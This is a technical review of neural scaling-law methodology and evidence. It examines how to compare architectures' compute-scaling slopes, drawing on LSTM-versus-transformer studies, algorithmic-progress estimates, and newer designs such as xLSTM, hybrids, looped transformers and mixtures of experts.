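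Disagreements of this size can arise within a single set of models. The Gemstones suite is a collection of transformers that vary in width and depth. Ferbach and colleagues report that the best model size in Gemstones grew with compute C at rates from C^0.46 to C^0.80, depending on how researchers fitted the data. That range includes both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's estimates. The frontier's slope was much steadier, with an exponent of about 0.052 across the range of compute. This is what one would expect if loss changes little with model size near the optimum, and it is encouraging for comparisons between architectures, which depend more on the frontier's loss than on the model size that achieves it.

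### Making the comparison fair

One remedy for unstable fits is to estimate fewer unknowns. Volkova and colleagues fitted all five values to AdamW only, then kept them fixed and gave every other optimiser two factors of its own:

L = A/(ρN·N)^α + B/(ρD·D)^β + E

An optimiser with a ρD of 2 does as well as AdamW would with twice the data, and ρN is the equivalent factor for model size. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the product of the two factors is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the same at every scale. In one family of models, Muon had a ρD of 2.08 and a ρN of 0.96, a gain of about two. In another family, its gain was about 1.4.

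They then tested the method by fitting only to models with fewer than a billion parameters and predicting the loss of models with 1.5 billion. Shared exponents gave less than half the prediction error of separate fits for every optimiser. On the runs used for fitting, shared exponents did much worse than separate fits, with more than 20 times the error in the first family. The extra freedom of the separate fits had apparently let them match noise. The test is mild, though, because it extends the range of model sizes only slightly.

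A method that assumes a shared exponent can't detect a difference in slope, but it is a useful baseline for testing a claimed one. Someone who claims a difference can fit the small runs of two architectures twice, once with shared exponents and once with separate ones, and see which fit better predicts larger runs. If separate exponents don't predict better, the claim has little support, even if the fitted exponents look very different. A shared exponent is also a reasonable starting assumption because, in some theories, architecture has little influence on it.

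The ratio law of Held and colleagues tests for a difference directly. It treats the new method's loss divided by the baseline's as a power of compute, with no floor in either loss:

G(C) = γ·C^Δ

Here Δ is the baseline's exponent minus the new method's, so a negative Δ means the new method improves faster. The fit has only two unknowns. To test whether the sign of Δ could be due to chance, the researchers use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data with replacement and fits Δ again. They interpret Δ only if its sign is significant at the 5% level, and they recommend this as standard practice.

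The missing floor is a serious weakness when the loss is measured on ordinary text. For the constant-shift rival, the ratio to the established architecture rises from 0.89 to 0.95 over a millionfold increase in compute, although the exponents are equal. With enough runs, this false difference would appear significant in the bootstrap, which measures noise in the data, not errors in the formula. The bootstrap can also miss the effect of choosing which runs to include. Barkeshli and colleagues found that nearly all their exponents changed with the range of compute they fitted, and that their bootstrap intervals didn't account for this.

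A researcher can correct the ratio law by subtracting the same floor from both losses and repeating the test with several plausible floors. Plotting the compute-equivalent gain against compute, as Chen and colleagues did for their growing transformers, may be simpler. The gain compares the two methods at equal loss, so it doesn't depend on a floor within the measured range.

Good statistics can't correct for one side of a comparison being better tuned. For example, Held and colleagues found that Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as compute grew. This agreed with an earlier study by Wen and colleagues, whose training settings they had used. But Ferbach and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues found a steady gain of 1.3 to 1.4 for optimisers like Muon once they adjusted the settings properly for each model size. Muon's shrinking lead may therefore come from settings that suited small models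 better than large ones. The missing floor in the ratio plot would also make a constant gain look like a shrinking one.

To tune carefully, Ferbach and colleagues tried learning rates a factor of two apart for each optimiser at each of the smaller model sizes, then tried finer steps around the best one until at least two worse values lay on either side of it. For the largest models, where a search would take too much compute, they extrapolated each optimiser's own trend. The best learning rate fell roughly as the 0.52 power of model size for AdamW, and as the 0.71 power for one of their new optimisers. Their largest model was 333 times the size of their smallest, so someone who started with the right learning rate for the new optimiser at the smallest size and scaled it by AdamW's rule would end up about three times too high at the largest. Because this error grows with scale, it would make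 the new optimiser's scaling slope look worse. The same could easily happen to a new architecture that inherits the transformer's settings.

How operations are counted can also change the fitted exponent. Including embeddings raised the exponent of Ferbach and colleagues' AdamW runs from 0.065 to 0.074. The losses were the same, but the compute count rose proportionally more for small runs, so the same fall in loss took place over a narrower range of compute.

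Attention poses a similar problem, which matters more when the rival architecture uses less attention or none. The common estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the compute attention uses to compare tokens with one another. With texts of 2,048 tokens, this adds 67% to the non-embedding compute of a transformer 512 units wide but only 13% for one 2,560 units wide, according to the formula that Ferbach and colleagues take from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Leaving it out understates how much compute small transformers use and lowers the transformers' exponent from 0.069 to 0.065. A new architecture could therefore seem to have a steeper slope just because the researchers left this compute out for the transformer.

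Finally, a comparison should state whether the two models have equal parameters, data, operations or training time, because the winner may depend on which is held equal. Looped transformers, for example, do better at equal size than at equal compute. Volkova and colleagues found in their experiments that using the optimiser SOAP instead of AdamW was equivalent to having 2.57 times as much data. When they replaced data with running time in the formula, the factor fell to 1.44, because each step of SOAP takes longer. Running time also depends on hardware and on how well engineers have optimised the code, so comparing by running time usually favours the established method. Comparing by operations is fairer to a new idea, although running time is closer to what a developer pays for.

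Architectures given equal compute can still divide it differently between model size and training data. Many studies give every model the usual 20 tokens per parameter. If an architecture's best ratio is different, its loss curve will lie above its true frontier, and if that best ratio changes with scale, the gap will change too and alter the curve's slope. The best ratio is not settled even for transformers. Videau and colleagues calculate that, at the largest training budgets, the best ratio from their formula differs a hundredfold from that of the standard one, and theirs tracked the measured trend better. It is safer to find the ratio that gives the lowest loss separately for each architecture, at several compute budgets.

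### A checklist for a claimed difference in slope

1. Both curves use the same formula and the same floor, and the difference survives other plausible floors.
2. Both cover the same range of compute, and the difference survives dropping the smallest or the largest runs.
3. The researchers tuned both architectures with equal effort at several model sizes, including the baseline.
4. They counted operations in the same way for both, including embeddings and attention.
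5. They state what they matched, and each architecture has its own best split between size and data at every budget.
6. They give an error bar for the difference in slope itself, and it excludes zero.
7. Separate slopes predict larger, unseen runs better than a shared slope does.

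## What did the curves show when transformers replaced LSTMs?

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best available test of whether a steeper scaling curve would have been visible early, because researchers have measured curves for both architectures. But they made those measurements late. The best-known early comparison dates from 2020, and the most detailed one for language models dates from November 2025.

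### Early measurements in text and speech

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, with the same 1,024-token context, and measured the loss at each position in the text. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on the earliest tokens, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' kept improving through the whole context. This is what one would expect if the LSTM's fixed-size memory fills up. The measured gap between the two architectures therefore depends on how long the test texts are.

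Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs by the number of parameters outside the embeddings rather than by compute, so their comparison doesn't show how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. They also reported no scaling exponent for the LSTMs.

Fitted slopes for both architectures came a year later, in Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021). They trained both kinds of network on 23,000 hours of voice recordings to predict roughly the next tenth of a second of sound. Both loss curves approached the same floor, 0.306. The reducible loss, which is the part above that floor, fell with compute with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving it took about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol expected transformers to overtake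 them as models grew. By the gain formula, the transformer's gain would then rise by about 40% with every tenfold increase in compute.

This is weak evidence for a difference in slope. Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models and give no error bars for the slopes. The best losses, around 0.32, were also very close to the floor, which a separate fit to fully trained models put at 0.316. A floor that high would remove most of the reducible loss that the best models had left.

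### The 2025 experiments

Gundlach and colleagues compared the two architectures on text in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained every model on C4, a public collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens, with 40 training tokens per parameter. They followed a strong 2017 recipe for the LSTMs and used a single layer, because a two-layer version did worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

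They trained a modern transformer and a version with four components switched back to roughly their 2017 form: the activation function, the normalisation, the way the model represents a token's position, and the learning-rate schedule. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget from 10^16 operations upwards.

| Architecture | Exponent | Coefficient |
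|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Transformer, modern | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fits to 2017 compute budgets gives a ratio of 77. On these fits, the ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The two fitted curves cross at around 10^13 operations, a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. The transformer was therefore ahead throughout the measured range, and an experimenter working at that scale could have chosen it without having to predict that it would overtake the LSTM.

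Later refinements hardly changed the slope. The modern transformer's exponent is only about 4% higher than the 2017 version's, and at a loss of 5.3 all four changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for individual changes gives 3.55, so the benefits overlap a good deal. When they trained the modern transformer with SGD, an older optimiser, it needed 1.67 times as much compute as with AdamW, but the slope was about the same.

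### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

These experiments were meant to explain a much-quoted estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues had collected published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling formula in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and data, with an effect that grows exponentially with publication year. From the fit, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This compounds to a gain in compute efficiency of around 22,000 times from 2014 to 2023.

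Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. They hadn't observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and they warned that the calculation doesn't account for how gains depend on scale. The rate is also very uncertain. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, they combined the estimates from their statistical models and got a halving time of between 1.7 and 22.5 months. At 22.5 months, nine years of progress would be about a 28-fold gain.

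When Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on a small transformer, they could account for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of ten. Most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained until they let the benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers grow with compute.

| Source of the gain by 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with model sizes set by Kaplan and colleagues' advice | 352 |
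| Switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size | 3.7 |
| Later refinements and mixtures of experts | about 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |
| Still unexplained | about 6.5 |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total gain. Because the gains multiply, this is a share of the logarithm. The first two gains, 352 and 3.7, multiply to about 1,300, and the logarithm of 1,300 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360. The third row includes the roughly twofold gain from mixtures of experts.

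Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352 from the curve of their 2017-style transformer, not from a separate set of training runs. They adjusted that curve to show how much worse the transformer would have been if developers had followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size. They made no such adjustment for the LSTM. If developers had sized both architectures well, the change of architecture alone would have given a figure of about 1,300.

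### How far to trust the 2025 result

The experiment avoids several problems that often spoil such comparisons. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, trying eight values at each of 11 model sizes. They counted operations with a profiler, which records what the hardware computes, instead of using the usual formula. The exponents changed relatively little when they assumed floors from 1.6 to 2.2. The exponents for the LSTM and the modern transformer differ by 0.026, with error bars of at most 0.001. A real difference in slope within the measured range is therefore quite likely.

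It is much less certain that the difference persists at larger scales. The models are tiny, and the lowest loss at which Gundlach and colleagues compared the two architectures was 4.4, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1.2%. By the usual estimate, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train. On the trend they use, notable models reached about 10^22 by 2023, so the total of 3,360 depends on extending both lines by a factor of around 50,000 in compute.

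They tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% wider or narrower. If the curves keep their measured losses at 10^16 operations, the total gain in 2023 ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this second range is too pessimistic because fixing the coefficients also changes the losses in the range they measured. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. These differences make the size of the result much less reliable than its direction.

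The choice of LSTM is a bigger problem than the error bars. The largest LSTM was 384 units wide and had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters were in the embedding table, and only about 1.2 million were in the recurrent layer that makes it an LSTM. The largest transformer had around 16 million parameters outside its embeddings. An LSTM's curve could easily change slope once the recurrent layer makes up most of the model.

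A large LSTM would also have more layers. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, so an LSTM 2,560 units wide would have ten. The extrapolation to 2023 therefore describes a very wide single-layer LSTM that nobody would have built. The LSTM may also have been handicapped because its training signal reached back only 32 tokens, although the sequences were 128 tokens long. But the short sequences probably helped it, since it falls behind mainly on later tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

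Machine translation offers a rough check. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the transformer needed 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, to translate English into French equally well, but only nine times less than GNMT, Google's 2016 system. At the compute the transformer used in each comparison, the curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer predict a gain of roughly 55 for Seq2Seq, which is close, and 150 for GNMT, which is far too high. Translation is a different task, so this could be a coincidence. But GNMT was an LSTM with attention, and Seq2Seq had no attention. If that explains the difference, much of the transformer's advantage came from attention, which the best LSTM translation systems already had by 2016.

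Ho and colleagues' data also suggest a smaller gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at least in its earlier version, attributes to them an estimate of a 60-fold gain from the LSTM to the transformer, but that is close to Hernandez and Brown's Seq2Seq figure, which Ho and colleagues quote. Their own central estimate was 7.2, later revised to 9.6, with a range from 4.3 to 34.5. But their formula gives all architectures the same exponents, so it couldn't have detected an advantage that grows steeply with scale.

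### Was there a 22,000-fold gain to explain?

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that rates of progress estimated from published models can be misleading because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Suppose a company with better algorithms can lead the market with a modest dataset, so it doesn't use a larger one. Across companies, extra data will then appear to help less than it does. The fitted exponent on data will be too low, and the formula will overstate the gains from the passage of time.

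The formula can also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, it attributes to data some of the gains that came from algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit put it at about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that their fit overstates the rate by a factor of about nine. Because the yearly rate compounds, dividing it by nine would reduce a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, rather than the roughly 2,400-fold gain left by dividing the total by nine.

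A total of three is hard to believe, because the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM even in tiny models. Part of the gap between the exponents may arise because Ho and colleagues' main fit has no floor, which lowers an exponent a lot. Omitting the floor should also lower the estimated yearly improvement by a similar proportion, so the rate would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill also warns that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

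The total of 3,360 can't be checked against the 22,000, because the true figure could be far from both. The evidence for a steeper slope comes from the experiments themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it credits Gundlach and colleagues with showing "conclusively" that past algorithmic progress was biased towards large scales. It illustrates the idea with an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping unless compute grows as well. The small experiments are evidence against the usual assumption that a gain is the same at every scale, but they can't establish how strong the bias was for the largest models.

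A critic argues in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. This is a fair objection to any claim that algorithms other than the transformer contributed little, but it is weaker against the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues measured directly. Many of the critic's examples also come from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were released after the period Ho and colleagues studied.

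### What could an observer in 2017 or 2018 have known?

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reported translation results in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones. The larger of its two main models scored 28.4 from English to German, more than two points above the best earlier system. It scored 41.0 from English to French, using less than a quarter of the previous best model's training compute. These results showed that the transformer was better, but there were far too few of them to estimate the slope of a scaling curve.

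They don't give a reliable gain at a single scale either. A figure of 10-fold to 100-fold later came up in a debate between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how abruptly AI will advance. A re-analysis of the paper's results table found anything from no speed-up to more than 300-fold, depending on the calculation, with a very large gap between the German and French results. The gain also depends heavily on which earlier systems the transformer is compared with. The best ones were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models and use compute very inefficiently. Measured by BLEU score per unit of compute, the transformer's gain looks about ten times smaller against single models than against ensembles.

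Tracking the lowest published losses would also have given little early warning. Their trend changed slope by less than a factor of two when transformers took over from LSTMs, which is one argument against treating the transformer as a sudden leap. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress by splitting their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked much faster after the 2017 split, but only slightly faster after the others. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test could easily have missed a smaller one.

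The 2025 experiments are compatible with a small bend in the trend. If compute grows at a steady rate, reducible loss falls about 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale with an exponent of 0.093 as with one of 0.067. An observer would have needed several years of results to distinguish such a bend from noise, and the sharp rise in compute spending around 2018 would also have bent the trend.

The absence of a jump is harder to explain. A 77-fold gain equals about three years of scaling if compute grows fourfold a year, and it should have appeared as soon as developers switched. Perhaps the best LSTMs of 2017 were much better than the plain one in the experiments, or the first transformers were too small or too poorly tuned to realise the gain. Ho and colleagues' revised estimate of 9.6-fold would equal only about 20 months of scaling, which is easier to reconcile with a smooth record.

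An observer could have learned far more by training small models. The method was available by December 2017, six months after the transformer appeared, when Hestness and colleagues published their scaling curves. The hardware was available too. The final experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took three days on eight V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The larger translation model in *Attention Is All You Need* took three and a half days to train on eight chips of the previous generation.

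Knowing how to run the comparison well would have been harder, because in 2018 nobody had worked out how much text to give a model of each size. Kaplan and colleagues still got this wrong in 2020. An observer who found a steeper slope would also have had good reason to doubt it, because Hestness and colleagues had just reported that better models shift the curve without changing its exponent.

Someone who trusted the slopes anyway could have changed their forecast a lot. If compute grew fourfold a year from the 2017 level, then on the 2025 fits, transformers would take about five years to reach a loss that LSTMs would have taken ten years to reach. Roughly half of that five-year difference comes from the advantage transformers already had at 2017 compute budgets, and the rest depends on the two lines staying straight far beyond the largest model in the experiment.

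## Do newer architectures improve faster with compute than the transformer?

An observer today would compare a new architecture with the transformer, not the LSTM. Most architectures that beat the transformer on language do so by a factor that doesn't clearly grow with compute, though one recent design has a slightly steeper fitted curve. The only large difference in slope comes from a chemistry problem, where the better architecture has a physical symmetry built in.

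In an early comparison, Tay and colleagues trained ten architectures on language under matched conditions. According to *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), the curves differed by architecture and the rankings changed with scale, so a developer who picked the best small model could have chosen the wrong architecture for a large one. A change in ranking means that two curves cross within the measured range, but it doesn't show whether they keep diverging afterwards.

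In December 2023, Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, a recurrent model that adjusts how much of its memory it keeps as it reads each token. Its scaling curves, for models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters, roughly matched those of a well-tuned transformer. This was impressive for a model without attention, but it doesn't show that Mamba improves faster with compute than the transformer.

### xLSTM

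Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, training 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. An xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM whose recurrent layers can process a whole training text in parallel. The transformers used Meta's 2023 Llama 2 design. Training budgets ranged from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 operations, a 30,000-fold range, and all the runs together used about half as much compute as Chinchilla. Both kinds of model were trained on the same filtered web pages, mostly in sequences of 8,192 tokens.

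xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every budget, but its loss didn't fall any faster. Beck and colleagues fitted power laws without a floor, one for each ratio of training tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's exponent | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM's exponent | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

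The transformer's exponent is slightly higher at every ratio. Taken literally, the exponents at 22 tokens per parameter mean that xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain shrinks by about 14% with each tenfold increase in compute. But these fits used only 66 of the 672 runs, so each exponent depends on about half a dozen models. Differences this small can also have causes other than architecture. Ferbach and colleagues report that better initialisation raised a transformer's exponent from 0.051 to 0.056, a bigger change than any in the table.

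xLSTM's advantage seems to come from what it spends compute on. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size for the best model at each budget, the transformers and the xLSTMs fell close to a single line. The best xLSTM for a given budget was simply larger than the best transformer, and it trained on about as many tokens. Attention costs more per token as the text gets longer, but a recurrent layer doesn't, and the compute this saves can pay for more layers or wider ones.

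If this is the whole explanation, the gain should depend on the length of the training texts. Beck and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with texts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the texts got longer, the best transformer for a given compute budget became much smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size.

The gain should also shrink as models get wider, because attention's share of the compute falls. Under Ferbach and colleagues' formula, attention over 8,192 tokens adds about 133% to the rest of the compute in a transformer 1,024 units wide, but only 33% in one 4,096 units wide. An architecture with none of this extra compute would cut compute per token by a factor of 2.3 at the smaller width and 1.3 at the larger. This shrinking gain could be why xLSTM's slope is slightly gentler, though leaving out the floor probably contributes too.

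xLSTM has a lower loss than transformers throughout, and in that sense it "outscales" them, as Beck and colleagues write. But to predict a growing lead, a forecaster would need xLSTM to have a higher exponent. The results give little reason to expect its lead to grow unless developers also keep training on longer texts.

Three of the five authors list an affiliation with NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and the team adapted the training recipe for both architectures from one designed for xLSTM. This could have put the transformers at a disadvantage. But the transformers' best size grew with compute as C^0.575, very close to the C^0.571 that Porian and colleagues found with a similar learning-rate schedule, so the baseline seems normal. Any bias in xLSTM's favour would also make it more striking that its exponent was no higher than the transformers'.

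### Hybrids

Hybrid models keep some attention layers because recurrent layers can't reliably look up individual earlier tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to include recurrent layers too. Suppose a model has to follow a ball under one of five cups through a series of swaps. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long series. Some recurrent layers can, although Mamba's original ones can't. Assuming the same conjecture, the paper proves that a hybrid can solve problems that need both such tracking and lookup, and that neither kind of layer can solve alone.

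The hybrid's measured advantage over the transformer was modest. Their scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable, and the advantage came from a lower coefficient on data. Based on these fits, a transformer would need a projected 1.3 to 1.9 times as many training tokens to match the hybrid. The hybrid can provably do more than a transformer, but ordinary text may seldom require the extra ability, which could explain the small gain.

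In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted separate scaling laws to a transformer and six hybrids, and the loss curves closely overlapped. Each hybrid kept full attention in half its layers and used layers that need less compute for the rest. Three used a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the most recent ones, and the other three used recurrent layers, including Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. The models had between 15 and 477 million parameters outside the embeddings and trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter.

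An architecture can have a useful advantage even when its loss curve appears to overlap the transformer's. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 1% takes 22% more compute, but a 1% gap is hard to see on a graph. Qiao and colleagues also compared models of equal size trained on equal numbers of tokens, which leaves out the compute the hybrids save. At their context length of about 16,000 tokens, attention uses more compute than everything else combined in the largest transformer they trained. Replacing half of the attention layers with ones that need much less compute would therefore save roughly a third of the total. Like xLSTM's advantage, this saving shrinks as models get wider, unless the texts get longer too.

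The same experiment shows that comparing architectures early in training can mislead. The hybrids at first differed a lot on a measure of how well models use distant parts of a long document, but these differences mostly disappeared with more training. The hybrid with the largest sliding window, 2,048 tokens, was the slowest to improve. In all six hybrids, the full-attention layers did nearly all the long-range retrieval. Qiao and colleagues argue that a large window already supplies most of what a model needs to predict the next token, so training puts less pressure on the full-attention layers to learn to look further back.

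### Looped transformers

How looped transformers compare with standard ones depends on what researchers hold equal. Schwethelm and colleagues held compute equal, measured in operations per token, and found that looping did worse. In their fitted law, running a block of layers r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. Four passes therefore take as much compute as four separate blocks but are worth only about 1.9.

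Equalising operations this way leaves the looped model with fewer parameters, which could explain its deficit. Mixtures of experts can help separate the effect of having fewer parameters from the effect of looping, since extra experts add parameters but hardly any operations. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with and without experts, and with and without looping, on budgets from 5 × 10^16 to 10^18 operations. Without experts, the looped model did worse than an ordinary transformer, but with experts it did better.

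The reason seems to be that a token can go to different experts on its second pass. In seven of the eight layers, 25% to 53% of tokens went to a completely different set of experts the second time, and 4% to 14% went to exactly the same set. A layer with experts can therefore perform a different computation on each pass, even though its parameters stay the same.

But the comparison with an ordinary transformer favors the looped model, because only the looped model has experts. Adding experts made up for the looped model's deficit against the ordinary transformer, but a mixture of experts without looping still did better at equal compute, so looping itself made results worse. Loss also fell at nearly the same rate as parameters were added, with an exponent of 0.077 for the looped mixture of experts and 0.076 for the ordinary transformer. These are exponents on model size, so they can't be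 compared with exponents on compute.

A looped model did outperform an unlooped one in an experiment that held more things equal. *SMELT* (August 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, matched a looped mixture of experts to an unlooped one on operations per token, total parameters, and the size of the cache in which a transformer stores information about earlier tokens while generating text.

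In one of their matched pairs, the unlooped model had 12 layers, each 1,280 units wide with 192 experts. The looped model ran its middle six layers twice, so each token passed through 18 layers. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed the model to 1,056 units, which also made every expert smaller. They then raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The looped model had 2.9% more operations per token and 0.4% more parameters. The scaling fits use the measured operations, so the small excess in operations doesn't inflate the result.

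The researchers chose this design through small-scale experiments. Two passes gave a loss of 1.926, against 1.945 without looping. Three and four passes did worse than two, at 1.939 and 1.936, because the model had to be narrower still to offset the extra computation. The researchers also tuned the depth of the unlooped model. They then trained looped and unlooped models at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each architecture over compute budgets from 1.3 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^21 operations.

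The looped model's compute exponent was 0.250, against 0.237 for the unlooped one. Looping saved 6.8% to 10.0% of the compute at 10^20 operations and 14.7% to 18.0% at 10^21, depending on how sparse the models were. Both exponents are several times higher than those in the xLSTM table, but that comparison means very little because the *SMELT* fits include a floor and the table's fits don't. Beck and colleagues' fit with a floor implies an exponent of about 0.08 for xLSTM, nearly double the figure without one.

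SMELT's saving of 6.8% to 18.0% is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22. For the transformer over the LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of 7.9 and 29 and extrapolated to 77 at 2017 budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also cites an estimate by Sanderson and colleagues of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 operations, which is lower than 77 but still far larger than SMELT's gain. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, SMELT's saving equals between three weeks and two months of growth, while a 77-fold gain equals about three years.

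SMELT's gain also grows much more slowly, rising by about 10% with a tenfold increase in compute, while the transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubled. Even if the difference in slope were real and permanent, and the two curves crossed at today's largest budgets, it would shorten a 20-year forecast to 19 years.

The evidence that SMELT saves compute is stronger than the evidence that the saving keeps growing. At 10^21 operations, the 95% intervals for the saving all lie between 8% and 28%. In the extrapolation to 10^22, two of the three intervals run from zero to about 50%. The scaling exponents differ by only 5.5%, which would not be significant with noise like that in the Chinchilla runs. This comparison should be more precise, though, because both models in each pair were trained on identical text.

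Looping may not even be what makes the curve steeper. As Wang points out, the two models also differ in width, number of experts and attention settings, so the experiment tests the whole package. The number of experts is a plausible alternative cause. At Meta, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, treat looping as adding to a model's effective size:

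N_eff = N + κ1·N_loop·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ2))

Here N is the number of parameters, N_loop is the number in the repeated layers and R is the number of passes. The constant κ1 sets the most that looping can add, and κ2 sets how many passes are needed to approach that limit. When fitted to models with up to eight passes, the law predicted the loss at 16 passes with a typical error of 0.009. A power law like the one Schwethelm and colleagues used had an error of 0.031 because it overestimated the benefit of later passes.

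If a developer repeats the same share of the layers the same number of times at every scale, N_eff is a fixed multiple of N, so looping lowers the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent. In the version of the law for mixtures of experts, the number of experts can change the exponents. SMELT's looped model had 50% more experts than its rival in the pair described above, so its steeper curve could be due to the extra experts. This reasoning assumes the law has the right form, and a direct test would vary the loops and the experts separately.

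The comparison changes again if researchers match training time. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a looped mixture of experts with 20 billion parameters to an unlooped one with 30 billion. The looped model stores fewer layers, which frees memory on each processor. Gao and colleagues used this memory to process larger batches at once, which made the hardware run more efficiently. As a result, each training step took about as long as the unlooped model's, even though it required about 42% more operations by their estimate. The looped model performed substantially better. Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but scaling laws normally measure compute by the number of operations, which was not matched here.

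The researchers also compared two kinds of looping. The model that repeated each layer before moving to the next initially did slightly worse on benchmarks than the one that ran through the whole stack before repeating it. The layer-by-layer model took the lead only after about 1.2 trillion training tokens, far more than most small experiments use.

### Mixtures of experts

Most of these looped models are compared with mixtures of experts because those are now a standard design for large models. Estimates of the gain from mixtures of experts over ordinary transformers range from about twofold to 20-fold. In tests by Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, a mixture of experts could outperform ordinary transformers while using a third as many parameters per token. If both train on the same text, the mixture of experts needs roughly a third as many operations.

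Some of this saving is lost in practice. *Olmo Hybrid* cites work suggesting that mixtures of experts train at only 50% to 80% of an ordinary model's hardware efficiency. A threefold saving in operations would then cut training time by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.4.

Whether the gain appears to grow with compute depends partly on which formula researchers fit. In the *SMELT* scaling law, making a model sparser lowers the coefficient on model size but can't change the exponent, so the fitted gain is constant at any fixed level of sparsity, even if the true gain is growing. Meta's law allows the exponents to change with the number of experts.

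### Energy-based models

Some of the boldest recent claims about slope concern the Energy-Based Transformer. This model gives each candidate prediction a score, called the energy, which is lower when the prediction fits the text better. It starts with a random guess and adjusts it step by step to lower the energy. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, July 2025) reported an "up to 35% higher scaling rate" than a strong transformer recipe, measured against data, batch size, depth, parameters and compute.

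The advantage on compute was much smaller than the headline result. Gladstone and colleagues write that their models only "slightly" out-scale the transformer on compute and parameters, while the differences on data, batch size and depth were significant. This is what one would expect if each token takes more compute. Training works backwards through all the adjustments to the guess, which requires second derivatives and extra operations, so a model can learn more from each token and still be no better per unit of compute.

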